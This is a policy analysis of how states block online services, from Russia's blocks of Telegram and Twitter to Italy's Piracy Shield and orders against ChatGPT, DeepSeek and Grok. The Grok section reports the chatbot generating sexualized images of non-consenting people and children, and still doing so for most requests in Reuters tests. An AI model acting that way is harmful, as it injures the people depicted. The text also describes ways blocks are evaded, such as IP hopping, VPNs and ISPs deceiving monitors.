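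## Cutting access: how the block is carried out and where it fails

Once a judge approves a block, the authority must decide which companies to instruct, which method they should use, how to protect unrelated services and how to check the result. Russia is the best technical case to learn from because it has faced these choices repeatedly since 2016 and researchers have measured several of its blocks from inside the country.

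### Whom to instruct

A national block usually starts with access providers, which carried out most of Russia's block of LinkedIn in 2016. The American company had refused to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, as a law in force since 2015 required. A Moscow appeals court upheld the block on November 10, and access providers began carrying it out a week later. The block worked technically because LinkedIn did not try to evade it. But LinkedIn had only about six million registered users in Russia, so the block put too little pressure on the company, and it never moved the data.

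LinkedIn's app stayed in the Russian app stores until January 2017, when Apple and Google removed it at the regulator's request. Removal stops new installations and updates, but copies already on phones keep working as long as they can reach the company's servers. To cut off existing users, a regulator also needs the company's cooperation or a matching order directed at access providers.

India's 2020 ban on Chinese apps relied on app stores, app providers and internet access providers. On June 29, two weeks after a border clash with China in which 20 Indian soldiers died, the government banned 59 Chinese apps under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, citing national security. The best known, TikTok, had about 200 million users in India. By the next day, TikTok was gone from the Indian app stores and had begun shutting off its service to Indian users, with a notice that it was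 complying. The government also told access providers to block the apps' servers.

India's ban on TikTok probably worked mainly because TikTok withdrew from the country. A provider can recognize its customers by phone number, SIM card or account history, none of which a VPN changes. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had staff in India and hoped to return, so it had good reason to cooperate. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

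Users could also switch to other short-video services. Indian companies promoted apps such as Moj, Josh and Roposo, Instagram launched Reels in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. These substitutes kept the loss to users tolerable, as the endurance condition requires. However, India wanted to keep TikTok out, not to make it obey a particular order. An authority that blocks a defiant AI developer can't count on the developer to help.

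Cloud hosts rent out the servers that many services run on. Unlike access providers, they can shut a service down or move it to separate addresses that are easy to block. But the host may be as far out of the state's reach as the AI provider.

Payment restrictions still affect subscribers who return through a VPN, so an authority that wants a block to pressure the developer should instruct payment companies on the same day as access providers. Otherwise, subscriptions may keep renewing during the block.

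### The Telegram block of 2018

In 2017, the FSB, Russia's security service, demanded that the messaging app Telegram hand over the keys to decrypt its users' messages. Telegram refused and said that for some chats it could not comply, because users' own devices generated the keys. On April 13, 2018, a Moscow court ordered Telegram blocked, and the regulator Roskomnadzor began enforcing the order three days later.

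Roskomnadzor first had access providers block Telegram's own IP addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018). But Telegram had prepared by renting servers from Amazon and Google, which let it move from one address to another, a technique called IP hopping. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of the two companies' addresses. By April 18, it had blocked 18 of their sub-networks and more than 15 million addresses in total, according to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018). A week later, the total was almost 18 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018).

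The Russian engineer Leonid Evdokimov examined the three million blocked Amazon addresses and found that Telegram was using only 18 of them. *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) reports his analysis alongside interviews with access providers and engineers.

Meanwhile, other services failed across the country. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens, including a Moscow cinema's ticket sales, game networks, car-sharing maps and dental scanners that had to check their licenses online. Google's reCAPTCHA, a tool that keeps automated visitors off websites, stopped working for many Russians. The association of car insurers, which relied on reCAPTCHA, sold only a quarter of its usual number of online policies on April 23. In *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), a Human Rights Watch researcher described being unable to check in for a flight because the airline's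 website was down.

Roskomnadzor denied that it had caused the outages, and Meduza could not verify the cause of each one. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the outages began when the blocking did and affected services that relied on Google and Amazon. *In Russia, You Don't Have To Be A Telegram User* reports that the messaging app Viber attributed its call problems to its connection with Amazon's cloud. By April 25, Roskomnadzor's hotline had received more than 46,000 complaints, and 150 organizations eventually filed complaints over their losses.

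Roskomnadzor's deputy head, Vadim Subbotin, blamed the cloud companies, saying that Amazon and Google knew exactly which addresses Telegram was using and could isolate them for Russian access providers to block. This was technically plausible, since Cloudflare reportedly did much the same with X's traffic in Brazil six years later. But talks with Amazon had produced nothing by late April, and Russia had already blocked millions of addresses. Before a block begins, an authority should find out whether the cloud host will cooperate, and choose another method if it won't.

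Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. The communications ministry said it did so because blocking Telegram effectively was technically impossible and the company had agreed to block channels linked to drug sales and terrorism. That concession was modest, because Telegram had already deleted almost 5,000 chats and channels allegedly run by terrorist groups before the ban. Telegram's Russian audience had doubled since 2018, and some government bodies had kept official channels on it throughout the ban. In the compliance condition, *R*, the revenue that a block really stops, was close to zero.

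### The inspection equipment

The analysis site Re: Russia traces the country's current blocking system to this failure. Until 2019, Roskomnadzor kept a central list of banned sites and let each access provider choose how to block them. *Decentralized Control*, by Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, studied that arrangement. A law signed on May 1, 2019, required access providers to install inspection equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls remotely. Russians call this equipment TSPU, from the Russian for "technical measures to combat threats."

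Traffic passes through this equipment, so it can drop or alter data as well as read it. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, tested it from home connections in three cities and found that it acts on the destination's name in the message that opens an encrypted connection, on listed IP addresses, and on signs of QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. Filtering by name lets Roskomnadzor avoid much of the collateral blocking of 2018.

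The equipment also made blocking uniform. The researchers tested 10,000 domains that Roskomnadzor had recently added to its list. The state's equipment blocked the same 9,655 of them on all three connections. The filters that two of the three access providers ran themselves blocked only 1,302 and 3,943.

To find out how widely Russia had installed the equipment, the researchers tested for an unusual limit it places on packets, the units in which data travels. Computers can split a packet into fragments, and the equipment discards any packet with more than 45. The researchers sent packets in 45 and then 46 fragments to about four million points on Russian networks. If a machine answered the first but not the second, it was probably behind the equipment. About a million machines in 650 networks fit this pattern. The true number was probably higher, since the method misses equipment that sees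 only outgoing traffic.

A smaller state could afford something similar. Roya Ensafi, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019) that each device costs a few thousand dollars. The larger problem is oversight. The equipment blocked domains that were not on the official list, including Google's app store and NordVPN's website. Because these blocks were unlisted, they are hard to challenge in court, as are Turkey's secret throttling decisions.

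### The Twitter throttling of 2021

Russia first used the equipment on a large scale against Twitter. On March 10, 2021, Roskomnadzor said the company had left up about 3,168 tweets with illegal information. The regulator announced it would slow Twitter on all mobile devices and half of desktop devices, according to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021).

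Slow traffic can have innocent causes, so *Throttling Twitter* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether someone was slowing Twitter in Russia on purpose. The team recorded the download of a Twitter image on an unaffected Russian connection, then replayed the same data between their own server and other connections in Russia. The replay was slow even though Twitter's servers took no part in it. When the team scrambled the data so that no Twitter domain name was readable, the speed recovered. Further tests confirmed that the trigger was the domain name in the connection's opening message.

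The equipment held Twitter traffic to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second by discarding everything above that rate. At that speed, the 383-kilobyte test image takes more than 20 seconds to load. Volunteers also ran a speed test on a public website, which recorded large slowdowns in 401 Russian networks. Roskomnadzor had said it was slowing only audio, video and images, but it also slowed a domain that held code Twitter needed to run.

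Twitter shortens links with the domain t.co, and the first day's rule mistakenly slowed every domain whose name contained those characters, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. Roskomnadzor corrected the rule after more than 24 hours. The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI company. A careless rule for x.ai, the domain of Grok's developer, would also catch any other .ai domain whose name ends in x.

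Twitter eventually removed 91% of the material, and on May 17 Roskomnadzor stopped the throttling on fixed lines but kept it on mobile networks. The evidence doesn't show how much of Twitter's compliance was due to the throttling, because in April Russia had also fined Twitter 8.9 million rubles and threatened to block it completely from May 15. The throttling made that threat more credible, but Xue and colleagues go too far in treating Twitter's compliance as proof that throttling works.

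Russia carried out the threat after it invaded Ukraine. Its access providers began throttling Twitter again on February 26, 2022, and were blocking it by March 4, according to *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) by OONI, a project that collects the results of blocking tests from volunteers around the world. The new throttling limit was 600 to 700 bytes per second, less than a twentieth of the earlier one.

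### WhatsApp, Telegram and YouTube in 2026

Russia's second attempt to block Telegram has gone much further than its first. The app stopped working without a VPN at the start of April 2026, according to *By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* (2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times. In July, the FSB charged Pavel Durov in his absence with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026).

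The effect on users is less clear. In June, *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reported that WhatsApp and Telegram had each lost almost half their audience. *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (BFM.ru, 2026) reported that in October WhatsApp's audience was only a third below its level before the blocks and had been growing since July, while Telegram's was 26% larger than a year earlier. The WhatsApp growth appears in data on Android devices from the analytics firm Digital Budget, according to *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp\* рвануло вверх* (CNews, 2026).

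The two sets of Telegram figures are hard to reconcile and may measure different things. Russia was also restricting mobile internet as a whole during this period, so the fall in the spring was not entirely due to the blocks on the apps. IPI, a press-freedom group, describes users who had serious difficulty opening most websites even after the authorities eased partial shutdowns. The October figures do suggest that a block can work on most ordinary connections and still become less effective as users learn to get around it.

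YouTube has been slow for many Russians since the summer of 2024, when officials blamed Google for neglecting its servers in the country. *Какие популярные сайты, социальные сети и сервисы заблокированы в России*, a blog post by SimlpeHacker dated November 25, 2026, still listed video platforms among the restricted services.

### How to limit collateral blocking

Russia's mistakes in 2018 came from officials pursuing one target, while Italy has automated the blocking process. Its Piracy Shield system, which began in early 2024, is meant to stop illegal streams of football matches while the match is still on. A rights holder enters an IP address or domain, and access providers must block it within 30 minutes. The rights holder has to submit evidence, but neither AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, nor any access provider checks it before the block takes effect.

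*90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reports that less than a month after the launch, a rights holder entered an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On October 19, 2024, another rights holder entered a Google domain that supports Google Drive and YouTube. Italians lost access to both for several hours, and the effects continued into the next day because resolvers had stored the false answer. A domain name is usually a more precise target than an IP address, but blocking by domain still cuts off the wrong services if nobody checks the entry.

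AGCOM does not publish its list, so the researchers worked from a leaked copy and checked it against two public websites that look up one address or domain at a time. They confirmed that Italy had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domains by June 2025. Almost 99% of the addresses were still on the block list. Hosting companies reuse addresses, and Prado, one of the researchers, explains that when a pirate leaves, the next customer may inherit the block. The team found that the system had affected hundreds of lawful websites.

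At first, the owner of a blocked site could not ask for it to be unblocked. Since October 2024, AGCOM has had up to five days to act on a request, but the list of blocked sites is secret, so owners may not know their site is on it. A small shop blocked because of an unrelated football match could lose most of a week's sales.

It is also unclear how much piracy the system prevents. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) describes one study with encouraging results. But TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports a limited effect on piracy rates and growing losses for rights holders. Sommese and colleagues found signs that streamers had moved to other addresses, including IPv6 addresses, a newer type that the system could block but apparently never had.

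France's slower process has drawn fewer complaints. A rights holder reports a stream, a regulator verifies it, and access providers block it for a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why collateral damage has been rare, though the regulator's check should also help. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking, which may remove some of that protection.

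The researchers' recommendations in APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) include blocking by domain first, setting time limits, reporting openly and releasing mistaken targets quickly. The Internet Society's *Perspectivas sobre o bloqueio de conteúdo na Internet* (2025) advises against blocking but asks governments that do it to keep each block narrow, temporary and open to independent review. For an AI service, an order could put this into practice by:

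- listing exact domain names, and allowing IP addresses only if the authority has checked what else uses them
- giving each entry an expiry date
- publishing the list and a contact who can release a mistaken target within hours

An AI developer's main domains, unlike a pirate stream's, rarely change from hour to hour, so the authority usually has time for a human check. If the developer starts moving between addresses, the authority should go back to the judge or the cloud host before adding more addresses to the block list.

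### How to verify that the block holds

An authority can't rely on access providers to report their own compliance. During the Telegram ban, Russia checked them with a monitoring device called Revizor, which tried to open banned sites from inside each network. Some small access providers put the device in a separate part of the network where the sites appeared blocked, while their customers could still open them. One equipment vendor advertised this feature. Full compliance would have cut customers off from services such as YouTube, so a narrower order would have given the access providers less reason to cheat.

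A test's result also depends on where the test starts. The inspection equipment acts only on connections that begin inside Russia, so tests from abroad can miss a block. Researchers who rented servers in Russian data centers also found little or no blocking there. A reliable test has to use ordinary home and mobile connections from several access providers, and compare the target with a similar site that should be available.

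A test of the block should cover the app, the website and unrelated services that share the target's hosting company. The authority has to repeat the test because a provider can change hosts overnight. When X moved to Cloudflare, its app worked again in Brazil before Anatel, the telecommunications agency, could respond.

Public measurements are useful but easy to misread. Using OONI's data, *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) links Italy's 2023 restriction of ChatGPT to a fall in one type of failed request between March 27 and April 11. But the fall began before the Italian order and ended more than two weeks before ChatGPT returned, so it is weak evidence of the restriction's effect. OpenAI itself had withdrawn the service, and a test designed to detect interference by access providers may not register that.

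### What an access provider can separate on an AI service

Whether an access provider can block an AI model narrowly depends mainly on what the provider can see. It can usually see the server's name but not the encrypted request, which often contains the model's name.

| Target | What the access provider can usually see | Whether it can block the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own domain | The chatbot's domain | Yes |
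| API on the developer's own domain | The API's domain | Yes, for requests that begin inside the country |
| Model offered through a shared cloud service | The cloud service's domain | No, if other models use the same domain |
| AI feature in a search engine, office suite or social network | The product's domain | Only if the feature has a domain of its own |

#### A chatbot's own domain

A chatbot app is the easiest case, and technically the closest to LinkedIn. The authority should install the app, record every domain it contacts and list those that only the chatbot uses, leaving out shared services such as a sign-in page that also opens other products. Access providers can then block the listed names in the DNS and, if they have the equipment, in the opening messages of a connection. They should avoid blocking by IP address if the chatbot uses a content delivery network.

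Some chatbots are on a subdomain of a much larger site. Google's Gemini, for example, is at gemini.google.com. A filter that matches the full name can block Gemini without affecting Google's search engine and email, but a rule for everything that ends in google.com would block those too, repeating the t.co mistake on a larger scale.

This separation works only while the access provider can read the site's name. If the developer encrypts the opening message, the access provider may see only the name of a delivery company that thousands of sites share. The authority would then need that company's help or face the choice Russia faced with Amazon in 2018.

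#### An API on a shared cloud

Access providers can block the domain of a developer's own API as easily as the chatbot's. But many businesses reach the same model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, offers models from several developers at the same web addresses. The customer's software specifies the model inside the encrypted request, so an access provider can't block one model without blocking the others at those addresses.

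Blocking the cloud company's IP addresses would do far more collateral damage. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied Snowflake, a tool that helps people get around censorship by passing their traffic through volunteers' connections. It found that a censor could block more than half of the observed volunteers without losing access to any of the 100 most popular domains, because most volunteers were on home networks that host few websites. The damage rose sharply once the block list included major clouds such as Amazon, and commercial AI APIs are typically hosted on such clouds.

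A better option is to order the cloud company, which knows its customers and can switch off one model for accounts in the country. Amazon and Google did not give Russia that help in 2018. A state has a stronger position if the cloud company has a local subsidiary, local data centers and contracts with its government. The request is also more reasonable, since cloud companies routinely withdraw models from their catalogs and withdrawing one doesn't affect their other customers.

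Russia's filtering equipment blocked little or no traffic from data centers. A state that copied this design might cut off people who use a chatbot at home while companies' servers kept sending requests to the API. To stop those requests, the authority would have to extend the filter to data centers or forbid companies to use the model.

#### A model inside another product

An access provider cannot block an AI feature without blocking the whole product if both use the same domain and encrypted connection. This is the case for AI summaries in search results, and often for writing assistants in office suites and chatbots in social networks. Grok, for example, can remain available inside X when a state blocks only Grok's separate website and app.

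Some products send AI requests to a separate domain, and the authority can check for this by recording a product's traffic while someone uses its AI feature. If the domain serves only that feature, access providers can block the domain. They should first test the block on a small scale, because the product may freeze or fail when it gets no reply.

In most cases, though, only the product's maker can switch off the feature without disrupting the rest of the product. Many makers already release AI features country by country, so they have the controls to do this. The order should specify the result, for example that no account registered in the country can generate images, and let the maker decide how to achieve it. The authority can then use ordinary local accounts to check that the feature is gone and that search, email and documents still work.

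If a maker that also developed the model refuses, fines and limits on its other business in the country are likely to be more proportionate than a block on the whole product. They are also more credible threats, because the state can impose them without cutting off its own schools and offices.

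## AI services already cut off: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy stopped ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. Most of the resolved disputes ended within weeks, after the company promised changes. Either AI companies give in easily to blocks, or these governments asked for little.

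### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of card numbers, but it potentially affected only 440 users in Italy. Press reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to examine the whole service.

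Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an emergency order, which its board confirmed on April 8. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. It also said some of ChatGPT's answers contained false personal information.

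The Garante prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy rather than ordering a network block. A chatbot can hardly serve users without processing their data. OpenAI responded by geoblocking Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database run by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Such an order requires neither a judge's approval nor an access provider's help, but it has little effect if the company ignores it.

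On April 3, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On April 11, the Garante ordered the nine measures listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban on ChatGPT once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by April 30. The other two had later deadlines.

Most of the first seven measures required little of OpenAI. It published a notice about how it trained its models, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and put links to its privacy policy where new users would see them. It also changed its legal basis for training on users' data from a contract to "legitimate interest", which affected the justification more than the practice.

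OpenAI did less than the Garante had asked on the two harder measures. The Garante wanted a tool for correcting false personal data, or deleting it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching correction and that people could send requests by email or through the form. The Garante also wanted an age gate that would exclude minors based on the age they entered. OpenAI's gate excluded children under 13 but admitted anyone aged 13 to 17 who said they had a parent's consent.

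ChatGPT returned on April 28, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI sent its letter reporting compliance the same day, so the Garante had little time to test the changes first. It could confirm the notices and forms by opening the website, but it could not confirm whether ChatGPT's answers about people had become more accurate. In its 2024 decision, the Garante described the inaccuracy as far from solved.

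### What happened after the service returned

OpenAI was slower with the two remaining measures. Its plan for verifying users' ages was due to the Garante on May 31, and on that day it sent a list of possible methods without choosing one. On September 29, the day before verification was supposed to start, it said it had chosen the British company Yoti, which checks identity documents or estimates a person's age from a selfie.

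The last measure was an information campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content to be agreed in advance with the Garante. By the deadline of May 15, OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertisements in two newspapers and a page on its website. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected three days later. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but the Garante still considered the plans too small to reach the public.

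OpenAI argued that it had only about a month, few staff and little experience of such campaigns. That is plausible for a company that had launched a research preview six months earlier. But it had found the staff to meet the first seven measures in 17 days, when its access to Italy depended on them. After service resumed, the Garante could still threaten a new ban or a fine, but neither threat led OpenAI to produce a campaign the Garante would accept.

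### The fine and the Rome judgment

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide revenue in 2023. Of this, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, €9 million for the missing notices, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 bug to the Garante. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

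The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. The guarantee avoided the problem Brazil had in collecting its early fines against X, because the money would be available if the Garante won.

On March 18, 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company that processes data across borders normally answers to the authority of the EU country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish authority recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. That was three weeks after the Garante had formally charged the company and almost nine months before it fined OpenAI.

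The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones, such as inaccurate answers. The judge rejected this distinction because it had no basis in law and would make an authority's powers depend on facts that only a full examination could settle. She held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have transferred it to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with theirs.

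The judge accepted OpenAI's first argument and did not consider the other nine, so she never decided whether OpenAI had trained its models unlawfully. She also did not rule on the emergency order of 2023, which predated OpenAI's Irish establishment. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

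An EU authority can still repeat the 2023 order against a company with an Irish office. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. These measures can last at most three months, which would have been long enough for the ChatGPT dispute. The fine is harder to repeat, because a company can move a pending case to another country by establishing itself there before the final decision.

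### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025, the Garante used the same article of the GDPR against DeepSeek, whose free chatbot millions of people had downloaded within days. On January 28, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the service for information. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

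The Garante found that the app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough for Article 3 of the GDPR to apply to a company with no office in the EU. DeepSeek's argument that the GDPR did not apply is weak on these facts. Withdrawing an app suggests that a company does not want a market, but DeepSeek kept accepting Italian users on its website.

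On January 30, the Garante banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It found that they had given inadequate information about their use of data, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and failed to appoint an EU representative. Disobeying the ban carries a criminal penalty as well as fines, but the companies were in China and had no representative to receive either. The order gave no instructions to access providers, so closing the website to Italians was up to DeepSeek, although Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release about the ban, announced that the authority was "blocking" DeepSeek.

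The ChatGPT ban had also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company asked for a meeting within days, while DeepSeek denied that Italian authorities had any power over it. The Garante made the ChatGPT ban temporary and soon gave OpenAI a list of steps for ending it. The DeepSeek ban was "definitive" from the start and included no such list, so DeepSeek did not know what it would gain by cooperating.

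### South Korea's negotiated suspension

DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea in the same months. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that the company suspend its service while fixing its privacy practices, and DeepSeek accepted, according to Fortune (2025). The company admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law. BusinessWorld reported that it had also appointed legal representatives in the country the week before.

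The suspension covered only new downloads, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of February 15, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

The commission announced on April 24 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, which may have affected 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included users' chatbot prompts, which went to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

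Downloads resumed on April 28, after ten weeks. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean, named the four foreign companies that receive users' data, and let users refuse the transfers and keep their conversations out of AI training. The commission had told DeepSeek to delete the conversations it had already sent to Volcano, but an official said the commission could not yet confirm that DeepSeek had done so.

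### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfers of Germans' data to China. The GDPR allows a company to send data outside the EU only if the data will have comparable protection there. Kamp found that DeepSeek could not show this, because Chinese authorities have wide access to data held by Chinese companies and foreign users have no effective way to challenge it.

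On May 6, 2025, Kamp gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop the transfers, or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did none of these. According to The Edge Singapore (2025), she decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. In the compliance condition, *P* was close to zero.

Instead, on June 27, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said the two companies then had to review the notice promptly and decide whether to block the app in Germany. Anyone can send such a notice, and it does not oblige a store to remove anything. But a store that knows it is hosting clearly illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it leaves the content up.

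The notice is a clever way around a provider that nobody can reach, since Apple and Google have European subsidiaries and plenty to lose. But this approach works best when the illegality is obvious, and a store's lawyers could reasonably want a court ruling on whether Chinese law protects data as well as EU law. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reports that Google refused the request. If so, Google could make that choice because it had received a notice rather than a formal order.

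The Korean dispute is the only one of the three that has clearly ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks it as concluded on November 27, 2025. The commission presented its findings that day in a competition for good administrative work, which is weak evidence that anyone had verified the deletions. Italy's ban has no end date, and the Garante's published record of the case links to no later decision, so the ban is probably still in force in late 2026. None of the three measures affected the models that DeepSeek publishes for download.

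### Turkey's order against Grok's posts

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which bought X in March 2025. People can use it on its own website and app, and inside X, where they can mention Grok's account in a post and get a public answer.

In July 2025, Grok began answering some Turkish users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. On July 9, an Ankara court approved a prosecutor's request for restrictions under Law 5651, citing a threat to public order. The order reportedly covered about 50 posts, which only X could hide individually, though some headlines described it as a ban on Grok.

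xAI said that week that it was removing inappropriate posts and working to prevent hate speech. However, Grok had also praised Hitler in answers to users elsewhere, which caused an international scandal. The Turkish order may have contributed to the change, but xAI had strong reasons to make it anyway.

### The blocks of January 2026

Around the end of 2025, users discovered they could reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok to show the person wearing a bikini or less. Many users targeted women they did not know, and some targeted children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

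Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator followed on January 11. It had sent notices to X on January 3 and 8, and considered the replies inadequate because X relied mainly on users to report harmful images. The Philippines blocked Grok from January 16, citing its cybercrime and child-protection laws.

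These network blocks covered Grok's website and app but not X. Access providers cannot filter out a single account within X, so Grok's account there kept answering people in the blocked countries. People could also reach Grok's website with a VPN or, where the block covered only the domain name, a foreign DNS resolver.

The blocks missed the part of the service that had caused the scandal, since the public requests to undress people had been made on X. Closing that route without X's help would have meant blocking the whole social network. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines evidently thought that would disrupt their own users too much, or hoped that a smaller block would be a sufficient warning.

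### What X promised, and a test of it

X made its main changes to Grok while several governments were pressing it. On January 9, the day before Indonesia's block, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

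The blocking states then sought assurances of their own. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after its regulator met X's representatives and said the company had added the required safeguards. The Philippines also lifted its block that month, after xAI promised to remove the image-editing tools that had worried officials. Sources differ on the date. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter describing the steps it had taken. The ministry called the return conditional and said it would block Grok again if it found new violations.

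Reuters tested Grok's restrictions twice in January. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked Grok to sexualize them, often explaining that the person pictured had not consented. In the first round, which began on the day of X's announcement, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. In the second, on January 27 and 28, it did so for 29 of 43.

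The drop from 82% to 67% suggests some improvement, but it is small and might be due to differences between the requests. The test shows that Grok was still producing such images for many users two weeks after X's announcement. It does not prove that X broke its promises to the blocking states, because nobody ran it from those countries and X had promised different restrictions in different places. A regulator could have run the same test from Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon before restoring access.

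### India and Brazil demanded changes without blocking

On January 2, eight days before the first block, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene images from Grok. The ministry threatened to remove X's immunity under Section 79, as it had in the dispute over resident officers. Indian officials said that by January 11 X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

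Those numbers are easy to report, but they concern existing images and do not show whether Grok would refuse the next request. India's threat was also legally uncertain, because Section 79 may not cover a chatbot's own output.

Brazil took longer but examined X's answers more closely. On January 20, its data protection agency, federal prosecutors and consumer protection office jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented. X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. The three bodies said the company had provided no evidence of this and that their own staff could still get such images from Grok.

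On February 11, they turned the recommendation into orders, gave X five working days to prove it had complied, and threatened it with daily fines. X had already been suspended in 2024, so it had reason to take the threat seriously.

### The cases compared

| Case | Legal basis | Method | Length | What the provider conceded | Whether anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Ban on processing data; OpenAI geoblocked the country | March 30 to April 28, 2023 | Notices, objection forms, age gate based on users' own answers | Partly; the Garante later fined OpenAI over the campaign |
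| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Ban on processing data; no order to access providers | Since January 30, 2025; no end date | Removed its app before the ban; denied that the GDPR applied | Yes; the app was gone but the website still worked |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Recommendation under privacy law | DeepSeek suspended new downloads | February 15 to April 28, 2025 | Korean privacy policy, right to refuse transfers and training | Partly; deletion of transferred data unconfirmed when downloads resumed |
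| DeepSeek, Berlin | Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Notice to Apple and Google | No confirmed removal | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| Grok, Turkey | Law 5651 | Order against about 50 posts | No end date announced | xAI said it was removing offensive posts | No known test |
| Grok, Indonesia | 2020 regulation on online services | Network block | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | Letter describing new safeguards | Ministry promised to monitor |
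| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | Network block | January 11 to 23, 2026 | Additional safeguards | Regulator said they were in place |
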